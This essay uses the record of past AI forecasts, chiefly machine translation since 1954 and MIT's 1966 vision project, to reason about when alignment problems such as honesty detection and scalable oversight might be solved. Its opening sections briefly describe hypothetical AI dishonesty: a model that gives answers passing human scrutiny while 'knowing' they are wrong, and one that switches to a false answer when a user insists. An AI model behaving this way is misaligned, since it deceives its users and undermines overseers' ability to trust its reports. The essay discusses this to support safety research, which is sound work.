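# What past forecasts of "easy" AI problems say about when alignment problems will be solved

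## What does it mean to time an unsolved problem by the record of older ones?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have forecast the dates of their own results since the field began in the 1950s. In the early decades, some expected that machines would soon translate between languages, recognise objects in pictures, reason with common sense and prove theorems. Most of these abilities took much longer to arrive. A forecaster can use the record of these gaps between forecast and result to estimate how long an unsolved problem will take.

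This procedure is called reference class forecasting. The forecaster picks past cases that resemble the new one, uses their outcomes as a first estimate, and adjusts that estimate if the new case has unusual features. In 2005 the American Planning Association encouraged planners to add the procedure to their traditional methods, according to *From Nobel Prize to project management*. People who forecast AI use it too, and a short wiki entry, Issawiki's *Reference class forecasting on human achievements argument for AI timelines*, gives ambitious technologies and notable mathematical conjectures as examples of their reference classes.

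Alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, has open problems, and people want to know when they will be solved. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes one possible failure, in which a system confidently gives answers that stand up to human scrutiny but that it "knows", in a very broad sense of the word, are wrong. An overseer would then want a machine that detects the falsehood and a way to supervise work too difficult to check unaided, which researchers treat as separate problems.

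### Two open problems

Automated truthfulness checking covers machine methods for telling whether a statement is true, or whether a model is reporting what it believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes truthfulness, where a statement matches the facts, from honesty, where it matches the speaker's own beliefs. If a language model (an AI program that produces text) names Sydney as the capital of Australia however anyone phrases the question, its answer is false but honest. If another model answers Canberra in every neutral setting but switches to Sydney when a user insists, its second answer is dishonest as well as false. An atlas is enough to show that Sydney is wrong, but detecting the dishonesty requires some way of finding out what the model believes, and it is not obvious what "believes" should mean for a program. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test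 of honesty in language models, treats consistency as the sign of belief. It measures honesty by comparing a model's statements with its beliefs, and accuracy by comparing its beliefs with the facts.

Scalable oversight covers methods that let people, with AI help, judge work they could not judge well alone. If a model writes a hundred thousand lines of code overnight, the engineers cannot read it all by morning. They might have another model point out suspicious passages, but then they need a reason to trust that model. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares two standard definitions that locate the difficulty differently. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues asked how to align a model's training when scarce human attention limits the amount of oversight. Bowman and colleagues in 2022 were concerned with supervising systems that may be more skilled than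 their supervisors at most of what a task requires. A method could use limited attention very well and still fail once the work is beyond the ability of the people judging it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes the purpose as accurate supervision during training, even on tasks too complex for people to understand and verify directly.

### Why the date matters

A safety method is of little use if it arrives after the systems that need it. Shah and colleagues found it plausible that developers will build powerful AI systems by 2030. Partly for that reason, they favoured methods that developers can add quickly to existing training over approaches that might give stronger theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time. They also expect supervision to get harder as the gap between a system and its overseer widens, so a late oversight method would face a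 harder problem than an early one. The textbook chapter *Forecasting* notes more generally that whether transformative AI is 5 or 50 years away changes which safety approaches are viable.

The current debate about slowing AI down is partly about how long a slowdown should last. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wants to slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention "has time to keep up". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) judges that an extra year or two, if developers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which models AI progress, thinks this is far too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that very small risk requires many years of slowdown. Lifland does not expect anyone to learn within a year or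 two how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, even with AI speeding up the safety research.

Some of this difference is about the standard, since "greatly reduce" is a lower standard than "high confidence". The rest is about how long the work takes. A two-year delay would provide most of the time needed if the methods need three more years, but very little of it if they need thirty.

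Policymakers who act too early may lock in measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma".

### The inside view and the outside view

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of weekly meetings, each member wrote down how long it would take to finish a draft. As Kahneman recalls in *Beware the 'inside view'*, the guesses ran from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how long similar teams had taken from the same stage. Fox answered that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Minutes before, Fox's own guess had been in the same range as everyone else's.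 The team carried on and finished the book eight years later.

Kahneman and a fellow psychologist, Amos Tversky, later named these two ways of thinking the inside view and the outside view. The inside view is forecasting from the details of the case itself, as the team did when it extrapolated from its plan and two written chapters. The outside view is forecasting from the record of similar cases, which Fox supplied when asked. The project took eight years, and Fox's figure was seven to ten. Kahneman calls the close match a fluke and claims only that a well-chosen class of similar cases will show roughly where the answer lies.

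The planning fallacy is believing that one's own project will go to plan despite knowing that most similar projects have run late. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, trace it partly to people misjudging how small risks combine. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no union strikes and the weather holds. If ten such mishaps are independent and each has a 5 percent chance, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. Planners who consider the mishaps one at a time miss this because each is unlikely.

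The best-known measurement comes from *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), in which Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses to predict the day they would submit. Each student gave a best estimate and two others, one assuming everything would go as well as it possibly could and one assuming everything would go as poorly as it possibly could.

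| What the student assumed | Average forecast | Share who finished by their own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| Everything goes as poorly as possible | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

The theses took 55.5 days on average, slightly longer than even the students' worst-case estimates. Fewer than half of the students finished within those estimates.

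The students' forecasts were still informative, since those who predicted later dates tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual days. This is a reason to correct an optimistic forecast by some factor rather than discard it, although forecasts about unsolved research problems may be less informative than forecasts about a nearly finished thesis.

Buehler and colleagues also tried to correct the bias. They gave 123 students a short computer assignment and asked some of them to first work out how their past record with such assignments applied to this one. Those who did finished an average of 0.1 days later than they predicted, compared with 1.3 days for students who weren't asked to. Yet the typical error, whether early or late, was about the same, at 1.9 days for those who considered their record and 1.8 for those who weren't asked to. Students who considered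 their record guessed too late about as often as too early. Someone who applies the record of old AI problems to a new one can similarly hope for an estimate that is unbiased but has a wide margin of error.

A harder objection, which Kahneman and Tversky raised themselves, is that some problems are essentially unique, so forecasters have little or no relevant record to use. One of their examples was the date of an effective cure for leukaemia. An open problem in alignment looks much more like finding that cure than like finishing a student's thesis. Their partial remedy for projects that seem too different to compare is to measure something else. The costs of two development projects in unrelated technologies may not be comparable, but one can still compare the percentage by which each overran its budget.

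### Rates and unfinished cases

A reference class is a set of past cases, such as Fox's curriculum teams, that a forecaster judges similar enough to a new case to forecast it from their record. Kahneman and Tversky illustrate the trade-off in choosing a class with the sales of a new book. Other books by the same author are the natural comparison but may not cover the range of possible outcomes. Hardcover novels in general are plentiful but too varied to help much in predicting this one's sales. People disagree about which class alignment problems belong to.

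A base rate is how often, or how fast, an outcome occurred in the reference class. For Fox's teams, the base rate of never finishing was 40 percent.

The hazard rate is the chance that researchers solve a problem during a given year if it was still open when the year began. The term comes from survival statistics, where the event is usually a death or relapse. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) describes 825 women with ovarian cancer. About a third died within a year of diagnosis, so the hazard rate for that first year was about one in three, and it fell afterwards. Fox's teams had the opposite pattern, since none finished for seven years and then several finished within three. Because the rate changed over time in both groups, a single yearly figure would describe neither well.

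A censored case is a problem that is still unsolved when someone collects the data, so we know only its minimum duration. Four of the 37 thesis students had not submitted when the record-keeping stopped, two semesters after the survey. The average of 55.5 days leaves them out, so the true average must be higher. A historian of AI who counted only solved problems would likewise make past progress look faster than it was. Clark and colleagues point out that censored times always understate the real ones, and that the standard methods for handling them work only if cases drop out for reasons unrelated to how long they would have taken. That condition fails when researchers abandon a problem because it looks hopeless.

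### Three dates and a ratio

Timing a historical AI problem requires three dates. The forecast date is the year someone predicted when the problem would be solved. The test date is the year a system first matched skilled people on an agreed test of the problem. The use date is the first year people could rely on such systems in ordinary use without checking each output.

The slip ratio is the time a problem took divided by the time forecast for it. Suppose a researcher in 2000 predicts success by 2010, a system passes the agreed test in 2020 (the test date), and people stop checking its output in 2030 (the use date). The slip ratio is 20/10 = 2 at the test date and 30/10 = 3 at the use date. Three construction projects mentioned by Buehler and colleagues provide real dates for the same calculation.

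| Project | Year of forecast | Due | Done | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway to Canada's west coast | 1871 | 1881 | 1885 | 14/10 = 1.4 |
| Sydney Opera House | 1957 | 1963 | 1973 | 16/6 = 2.7 |
| Montreal Olympic stadium roof | 1969 | 1976 | 1989 | 20/7 = 2.9 |

These are notorious cases, so their average would be worthless as a base rate. The same delay also produces a higher ratio when the forecast was short. A one-year job that takes five years scores 5, while a twenty-year job that takes twenty-four scores 1.2, though both ran four years late.

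Deciding what counts as done is more awkward. Kahneman's team forecast that its book would take about two years, and it took eight, a slip ratio of 4. But by then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm and no school ever used the book, so if done means used, the project never finished. The Sydney Opera House that opened in 1973 was a scaled-down version of the one in the forecast. Medical statisticians face the same difficulty, and Clark and colleagues insist on stating what the event is and when observation starts and finishes. For a patient whose cancer returns after one year and who dies after four, the duration is one year if the event is recurrence and four if it is death.

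An AI problem can have several durations for the same reason. Scalable oversight methods might pass an agreed test, by helping people reach the right verdict on a fixed set of hard questions, long before any company could safely stop checking the verdicts. For honesty, even the date of passing a test is uncertain. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the concept "operationally undefined" where researchers cannot tell what, if anything, a model assesses to be true. Until they agree on a way to tell, they have no test for a system to pass and therefore no date to record.

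## How long did machine translation take after it was forecast within five years?

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer translating Russian into English. Leon Dostert, the Georgetown linguist behind the project, told them that working machine translation systems might be three to five years away. It took until 2024 for the best systems to outrank human translations in every language pair of a leading expert evaluation, and people still check machine translations when a mistake would matter.

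### The demonstration of January 1954

The system had six rules and a dictionary of 250 entries, which were whole words, stems or endings. According to *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004), the team chose more than 60 Russian sentences, most on organic chemistry and about 20 on other subjects such as law and military affairs. An operator who knew no Russian punched the sentences onto cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed an English sentence every six or seven seconds.

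One sentence that impressed the reporters began "Magnitude of angle is determined by" and then named the ratio of arc length to radius. The Russian original contains the word *ugla*, which the machine split into the stem *ugl-*, which could mean "coal" or "angle", and the ending *-a*. The machine selected the meaning using number codes that Dostert's colleague Paul Garvin had attached to each entry.

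| Entry | English 1 | English 2 | First code | Second code | Third code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ugl-* | coal | angle | 121 | none | 25 |
| *-a* | of | none | 131 | 222 | 25 |

1. The code 121 on *ugl-* starts a rule that checks the second code of the next entry. A 221 there selects the first English equivalent, and a 222 selects the second.
2. The next entry is *-a*, with the code 222, so the machine picks "angle".
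3. The code 131 on *-a* starts another rule, which checks whether the third code of the entry before it is 23. It is 25, so the machine prints "of" and moves it in front of the noun, which gives "of angle".

If the word had been *uglya*, the ending *-ya* would have supplied the code 221 and the machine would have printed "coal". Before the programming began, officials in Washington who knew no Russian followed the same instructions by hand and got the right translations.

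The machine used context to choose between meanings, but it looked at only one neighbouring entry and never chose between more than two words. The sentences included no negatives or questions, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Hutchins thinks a bigger dictionary would have let the system handle more chemistry sentences of the same patterns. For the other subjects, the team had written codes to suit the particular sentences in the demonstration, and he sees no way the program could have become general for those subjects.

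### What Dostert forecast

Dostert's prediction was narrower than people usually remember. *Electronic Translation* (1954), a notice in the *Journal of the Franklin Institute*, reports Dostert as saying that in five years, perhaps three, "interlingual meaning conversion by electronic process in important functional areas of several languages" might well be an accomplished fact. Dostert expected to start with a separate dictionary for each technical field and to reach everyday language later, so the forecast covered technical writing in several languages. It did not promise the quality of a human translator. Dostert also warned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and take an English book out at the other.

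IBM's director of applied science, Cuthbert Hurd, gave a similar date. He said the company would design a machine specially for translation, to be ready in three to five years. The Georgetown scholars believed they could finish the linguistic part by then. According to the *New York Times* report, the scientists also expected translation to become "quick, accurate and easy" within a few years, particularly in technical subjects (reprinted in full in Hutchins (1994), *The Georgetown-IBM demonstration, 7th January 1954*).

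Extrapolating from the original six rules, Dostert estimated that scientific and technical literature in general might need as many as a hundred, and that the six would remain basic. When Georgetown received money for a full project in 1956, its researchers studied the 1954 coding scheme for a few months and then dropped it.

### The box in the pen

In 1960 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* that such translation was out of reach for the foreseeable future. His argument rests on the sentence "The box was in the pen," which comes after Little John has looked for his toy box and finally found it. A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Readers pick the enclosure at once because they know roughly how big toy boxes and writing pens are. The text does not mention sizes, so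 a program gains nothing by looking at more of the surrounding words.

Colleagues replied that one could give the machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel called this "utterly chimerical" because it would require a universal encyclopedia, and even that would not be enough. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and endless similar facts. People infer such facts when they need them, and in 1960 nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

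Bar-Hillel accepted that such sentences might be rare in scientific papers. But if any occur, and nobody knows where, a person has to check the whole text.

The same paper explains why partial success misled people about how much work remained. Bar-Hillel estimated that a twenty-word Russian sentence might have a few tens of thousands of possible English renderings. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four, only 3^4 = 81 renderings remain, so it has eliminated more than 99 percent of the possibilities. But the four undecided words, a fifth of the sentence, are the difficult ones. Bar-Hillel expected the last 20 percent of the job to take many times the effort of the first 80.

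Bar-Hillel also coined the term "first-step fallacy" for the belief that a field's first success lies on a continuous path to its final goal, so that every later improvement, however small, counts as progress towards that goal. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus later applied the term to AI as a whole. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) repeats a comparison by his brother Stuart, an engineer, who likened the fallacy to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The Georgetown codes fit the description well, because adding words and rules to them would have produced more sentences about coal and saltpetre but would not have helped translate the sentence about the toy box.

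Bar-Hillel's pessimism was justified for decades, but he was wrong that no "existing or imaginable program" could work out which meaning of "pen" was intended. Today's language models do this easily. They learned the necessary knowledge from enormous amounts of text, so nobody had to write the encyclopedia by hand.

### The ALPAC report and the money

By 1964 the three American agencies paying for the research, the Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation, wanted independent advice, so the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), defined machine translation as going from source text to useful target text with no human translating or editing. The committee wrote that nobody had achieved this for general scientific text and that no such translation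 was "in immediate prospect". In 1962, after eight years of work, the Georgetown project had tried to produce useful output but needed human editors, and the edited text was slightly slower and more expensive to produce than ordinary translation.

The committee had better evidence than anecdotes. In one study, people read the same Russian documents in a human translation, in raw machine output, and in machine output that an editor had corrected. For physics texts the losses relative to human translation were:

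| Version | Accuracy | Speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw machine output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Edited machine output | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |

A patient specialist could therefore use the raw text, though ALPAC called it slow and painful to read, sometimes misleading and sometimes wrong. In one sample, the Air Force's system translated a reference to cells of different tissues in a space biology article as "cages of different fabrics in culture".

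ALPAC printed such samples beside the Georgetown sentences of 1954 and observed that the older ones read better. Hutchins considers this unfair because the later samples came from general systems working on unprepared text, while the Georgetown system was a demonstration built for a few dozen sentences. The comparison is still useful evidence about forecasting, because anyone who had judged the field by the 1954 output would have thought machine translation was nearly solved.

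The committee also doubted that anyone needed machine translation. About 500 translators were registered with the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no request for a full-time translator. The committee recommended supporting linguistics as a science, along with practical improvements to human translation such as automatic glossaries.

Large-scale American funding stopped for some twenty years. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, qualifies the usual story. The $20 million that ALPAC said the government had spent included other work, and spending on translation research was probably nearer $12–13 million. Georgetown had received nothing after 1963, before the committee met, and a project at the University of Texas continued until 1975. Still, few people in the United States were working on the problem for much of the period after 1966, so the number of years it took overstates the time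 spent working on it. A forecaster in 1954 could hardly have known that the funding would stop.

### From rules to learned translation

The systems that eventually worked did not grow out of the Georgetown rules. In the late 1980s researchers at IBM began to build translation programs from statistics. They collected texts that already existed in two languages, such as the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, and had a computer estimate from them how often a given word or phrase in one language corresponds to one in the other. To translate a Russian sentence *r*, such a program searches for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of

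P(*e*) × P(*r* | *e*)

The first factor measures how plausible *e* is as English, and the second measures how likely the Russian sentence would be if *e* were its meaning. In the Georgetown example, "coal" would score lower because English writers rarely put it near "arc" and "radius", so no one has to invent a code for *ugl-*. Bar-Hillel had distrusted this statistical approach. The paper on the toy box was an appendix to his 1960 survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, which has a section criticising "the Overestimation of Statistics".

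Neural networks displaced the statistical programs in the mid-2010s, and Google began moving its public translation service to them in 2016. A neural system converts the source sentence into lists of numbers, then produces the translation one word or word fragment at a time, using the whole source sentence and the translation so far. The statistical programs mostly pieced together short phrases, so they often missed connections between words that were far apart.

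Large language models, which are trained on general text and can do many tasks besides translation, have since overtaken the specialised networks. The field's main comparison of systems is the annual competition run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Google's Gemini 2.5 won most often in the competition's 2025 human evaluation. *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025) reports that dedicated engines such as Google Translate and DeepL scored below the language models on every task.

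### The parity claim of 2018

In March 2018, researchers at Microsoft announced that their neural system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. They tested it on about 2,000 sentences from the WMT 2017 test set. Bilingual raters saw each Chinese sentence with one English translation and scored the translation from 0 to 100. The researchers defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the system's scores and those of human translators. By that definition, the system matched the professional translations they had commissioned.

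Two groups reran the comparison that year with the same translations. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk asked professional translators to choose between the human and machine versions of single sentences and of whole documents. The professionals had no significant preference when judging how well single sentences carried over the meaning, but they preferred the human version when they saw whole documents. A machine that works sentence by sentence may translate a company's name in two different ways, which a reader can't notice by looking at each sentence alone.

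Antonio Toral and colleagues noticed that much of the Chinese in the test had been translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler than original writing. On sentences first written in Chinese, the human translators did better than the machine. Professional translators also distinguished human from machine translations more reliably than non-experts did.

Microsoft's result therefore holds for the test it used. But defining parity as raters failing to detect a difference is a weakness, because raters are more likely to miss a real difference when they are less skilled or see less context.

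### Where translation stands now

WMT has since adopted a stricter method for some language pairs, in which annotators mark each error and record its type and severity. They grade a human translation alongside the machine ones. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) collected the resulting rankings. In 2022 a human translation came first in all three pairs with data. The results for 2023 and 2024 follow.

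| Year | Language pair | Rank of the human translation | Share of its segments with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | English–German | 1st of 13 | 58.9% |
| 2023 | Hebrew–English | 1st of 13 | 30.2% |
| 2023 | Chinese–English | 12th of 16 | 86.7% |
| 2024 | English–German (two translations) | 6th and 9th of 19 | 41.9% |
| 2024 | English–Spanish | 8th of 15 | 18.6% |
| 2024 | Japanese–Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 31.8% |

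Careless human work might explain the 2023 Chinese–English result, but it explains the Spanish one poorly. The human Spanish translation had the smallest share of faulty segments in the table, and seven entries still beat it.

Human translation did better under another evaluation method in the same year. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, placed it in the top group for 7 of 11 language pairs. Some of the disagreement is probably noise in the judging. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that agreement between human annotators is often low and varies widely with the languages, the kind of text and the marking scheme. When Tencent had ten professional annotators score the same translations from 0 to 100, the standard deviation of the scores for each translation averaged almost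 16 points.

It is also getting harder to compare machine translation with unaided human work. WMT (2026) encouraged the translators who produced its 2026 human versions to start from machine output, and many language pairs have no human version at all. An automatic judge described in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) gave human-edited machine output an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, and translations that people wrote from scratch an average rank of 13.3. The judge may rank polished text higher, or it may penalise the freer choices people make when they translate without machine output.

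Literary passages were about as hard as news for the systems in the 2024 competition, although literature had been expected to be the last kind of text that machines would translate well. Time's *Translation Trouble* reported that Bar-Hillel had given up all hope of an acceptable machine translation of a real work of literature, and ALPAC thought machines were probably unsuitable for translating literature. The competition passages were much shorter than a novel, though, in which a translator has to keep up a voice for hundreds of pages.

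Translation scores for languages with little digital text have risen very quickly. *Hy-MT3* (2026), from Tencent, tested translation between Chinese and 64 such languages. Tencent's previous model scored 64 out of 100 and its new one scored 92, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 94. These scores call for some caution because the two graders were also language models, and one of them, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, received the highest score, 96. On translation between Mandarin and languages such as Tibetan and Uyghur, Tencent's main grading method gave GPT-6.1 Sol 92 points, but a second automatic method gave it 72.

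The smallest languages are even harder to assess. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) cautions that automatic scores are not known to be reliable for Bhojpuri and Maasai. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi as new target languages, and Tencent left all three out of its average for that test.

### The three dates

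The forecast date is 1954, and the forecast fell due between 1957 and 1959.

The best test date is 2024, when the top system beat the human translation in all three of the language pairs that WMT's annotators marked error by error. Someone who accepts single sentences as a fair test could choose 2018, but people read documents, and human translations still did better when raters read whole documents. The 2024 date applies only to a few widely written languages and to a comparison with ordinary translators, not the best in the world.

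Machine translation is not yet reliable enough to use without editing. In 5,000 samples of real-world text, Tencent found at least one accuracy problem in 56 percent of its previous model's translations. Mistranslations are 43 percent rarer in its new model, so about 32 percent of samples would still be affected if both figures count the same errors. Many of those errors may be trivial, and the strongest models may make fewer, but a law firm or a hospital would still want someone to check the translation. In the Tencent team's view, such errors determine whether people can use a translation without editing it, which is close to ALPAC's 1966 standard.

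Under a looser standard, the use date came long ago. Millions of people read unedited translations of web pages and menus, and by 1963 Georgetown had installed working systems at the Oak Ridge National Laboratory and at a European nuclear research centre in Italy. Dostert had spoken only of converting meaning in important technical areas, so a generous reader could say that those installations came close to what he described, a few years late. The slip ratio therefore depends heavily on which achievement we count.

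| What counts as done | Year | Years after the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories have working systems for rough translation | by 1963 | 9 at most |
| Raters cannot separate machine from human on single news sentences | 2018 | 64 |
| Machines beat human translations in expert error marking | 2024 | 70 |
| People can rely on the output without checking it | not by December 2026 | more than 72 |

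## What was the 1966 vision project meant to do, and when was it done?

Computer vision means getting machines to extract information from images, such as which objects are in a photograph and where they are. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) planned a much narrower project for the summer of 1966, although a famous story says it expected a student to solve computer vision that summer. MIT's machines could recognise toy blocks within two years, but programs could not reliably name cups and tools in ordinary photographs until the 2010s.

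### The plan for the summer

In *The Summer Vision Project*, a short memo dated 7 July 1966, Papert (1966) proposed using MIT's summer workers to build "a significant part of a visual system", and divided the programming among eleven named people. Their programs would take a picture from an electronic camera, split it into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", and describe each region. The final goal was to name the objects by matching them with a list of known ones. Papert set dates by which the programs should handle each kind of scene.

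| When | Scenes |
|---|---|
| July | Balls, bricks and cylinders that do not overlap, with one colour or texture on each face, against a plain background |
| August, first priority | The same shapes with complicated surfaces and backgrounds, such as a cigarette pack with writing on it |
| August, afterwards | Objects such as tools and cups |

Papert used a cylinder to illustrate how the programs would describe an object.

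1. One program measures the light at points in the picture through colour filters, and another joins neighbouring points with similar measurements into regions. A cylinder seen from slightly above gives two regions, its top and its side.
2. Other programs trace the boundary of each region and cut it into pieces. The top has one smooth, convex boundary. The side has four pieces, which are a straight line, a convex curve, another straight line and a concave curve, with opposite pieces parallel.
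3. A final program compares these descriptions with stored patterns and finds that they fit a cylinder.

The later steps depend heavily on the first. If a shadow splits the side of the cylinder into two regions, the stored pattern no longer fits.

Marvin Minsky, who led the research with Papert, was also optimistic that summer. In the annual report of Project MAC, the MIT computing programme that included the AI group, he wrote that he expected a "first-generation system for seeing" to be running by the autumn. He thought the problem was difficult "in an engineering sense rather than a theoretical one". But he also expected the analysis of real three-dimensional scenes to take up most of the group's attention indefinitely, so he cannot have thought a summer would be enough.

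### Where the story of the student comes from

In the popular version, Minsky asks an undergraduate, Gerald Sussman, to spend the summer connecting a camera to a computer and getting the computer to describe what it sees. Margaret Boden told the story this way in a 2006 history of cognitive science, citing Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI. Sussman really was an undergraduate, and Papert's memo names him as coordinator of the project's meetings and assigns him several of the programs to write.

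On the memo's fiftieth anniversary, a member of a computer vision laboratory in California wrote to colleagues that MIT had considered object recognition simple enough for undergraduates to finish in a few months. Turk (2016), in *50 years of computer vision*, replied that Minsky had once told a class that the group was "not so naïve" and had put Sussman in charge to bring in fresh eyes. Turk's recollection of Minsky defending his own project is weak evidence by itself, but the memo's wording supports this account.

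Leslie Lamport, later a leading computer scientist, was one of the project's programmers. Lamport does not remember the document *Summer Vision Programs*, which apparently describes the code Lamport wrote that summer, and considers it of no technical interest.

The real plan was still far too optimistic. Papert hoped to get from plain bricks to cups in about eight weeks.

### What the MIT machines could see

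By the time of the memo, MIT's machine could already find a single cube on a table and pick it up. Ten months later, Maguire and Arnold (1967), in *Intelligent robots*, reported that all it could do was stack identical blocks. Curved blocks were to come next. Minsky told them about a new program, still in preparation, that would first scan coarsely for colours and textures, then use the results to find boundaries. Papert had planned to have a very similar program working the previous summer.

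The first clear success with varied shapes came in the spring of 1968. Technology Review's *The Tricky Challenge of Making Machines That See* (1968) describes a demonstration in which the machine recognised blocks of various sizes and shapes and could stack them into the tallest possible tower or sort them by size.

By then the group had a harder target, which was for the machine to look at a structure of children's blocks and build a copy. The previous year's report, included in *1968–1969 Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1969), forecast that the machine would do this some time in 1969. It did so by March 1971, when *What's What* (Winston, 1971) outlined the programs behind the demonstration. Counting from mid-1968, the forecast allowed 1.5 years, to the end of 1969, and the work took at most 2.7 years, so the slip ratio was at most 1.8.

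The copying machine went beyond Papert's July goal in that it could handle blocks that partly hid one another. It used a method by Adolfo Guzmán, one of the eleven people in the memo. The program processes each corner in a line drawing of the scene. Where three lines meet in a Y, it records a link between each pair of the three surrounding regions, since they are probably faces of one object. Where one line stops against another in a T, it records no link, since one object is probably in front of another. Regions joined by two or more links count as a single object.

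The machine fell short of the July goal in other respects. Winston's *Heterarchy in the M.I.T. Robot* describes its world as white objects with flat faces, mostly bricks and wedges. Minsky and Papert's *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973* (1973) says the system was still limited to flat-faced objects with uniform surfaces, so seven years after the memo it could not deal with balls, cylinders, printed cigarette packs or cups.

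By 1973, at least one robot could handle simple curved objects. Freddy, at the University of Edinburgh, could identify the wheels, axles and body of a wooden toy car and put the car together, but it worked with a small set of known parts.

The delays did not make the MIT group much more cautious. In their 1973 proposal, Minsky and Papert set new milestones and said they would be surprised if any took as much as three years. These included a robot that could make a cup of instant coffee and a machine that could follow instructions in everyday English to find and replace a faulty part on an unfamiliar circuit board. No machine could do the circuit board task by 1976.

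### Why vision looked easier than it was

Seeing takes people so little effort that they cannot list its steps for a programmer. Minsky and Papert (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report*, pointed out that when we enter a room, we feel that we see the whole scene, although most of it is out of focus at any moment. They thought people are bad at describing their mental processes in general and have to learn to do it, much as scientists develop a theory.

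The difficulties became obvious when researchers measured what a camera receives. Arnold Griffith, a member of the MIT group, plotted the brightness across a picture of three dull white cubes. Some real edges between faces showed up only faintly, and a shadow, a spot of dirt and the reflection of one cube in another all left marks that a program could mistake for edges.

Most early programs worked in stages. They cleaned up the picture, strengthened its features, extracted edges and corners, grouped them into objects and then identified the objects. Mistakes at one stage carried over to the next. If each of the five stages is right 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, the whole sequence succeeds about 59 percent of the time (0.9^5). Minsky and Papert concluded in 1969 that improving each stage would not be enough. A program often needs some information about what the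 object is to determine whether a mark is an edge.

The computers were also extremely small for the task. The camera that Maguire and Arnold described could measure 1,000 × 1,000 points, and MIT was adding a memory of about 260,000 words. At one word per point, that memory would have held about a quarter of one picture. The later history of vision suggests that speed also mattered a lot, although John McCarthy, who was starting a similar project at Stanford, told Maguire and Arnold that the trouble wasn't computers doing things slowly "but doing them at all".

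Progress on other problems may also have made vision look easier. In 1964 Thomas Evans had written a program that solved shape puzzles from intelligence tests about as well as fifteen-year-olds, so recognising a cup might have seemed a modest next step. But in December 1970, Minsky and Papert wrote in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* that AI methods were quite advanced by human standards on puzzles and games, but that programs hardly approached "the competence of a small child" when a task required an understanding of space, time or people's desires.

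The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known version of this observation, known as Moravec's paradox, in the 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec wrote that it is fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. Moravec's explanation is that evolution has been improving perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so our brains do them well without conscious effort. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and we notice the effort because we are not very good at it.

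The paradox is only a rough guide to what will be difficult. Most people also catch a ball without thinking about how they do it, yet MIT's mechanical hand was intercepting thrown balls by mid-1966. The ball was small and stood out from its surroundings, so the program did not have to analyse its shape.

### What changed in 2012

In 2009 Fei-Fei Li and colleagues introduced ImageNet, a huge collection of photographs from the internet that paid workers had labelled with the objects in them. From 2010 an annual competition used part of it. Each team received about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, and its program then had to label new photographs. The main score was the share of these for which none of the program's five guesses was right.

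| Year | Error rate of the winning program |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 25.8% |
| 2012 | 15.3% |
| 2013 | 11.7% |
| 2014 | 6.7% |
| 2015 | 3.6% |

The 2012 winner was AlexNet, a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto. The runner-up, which used older methods, had an error rate of 26.2 percent.

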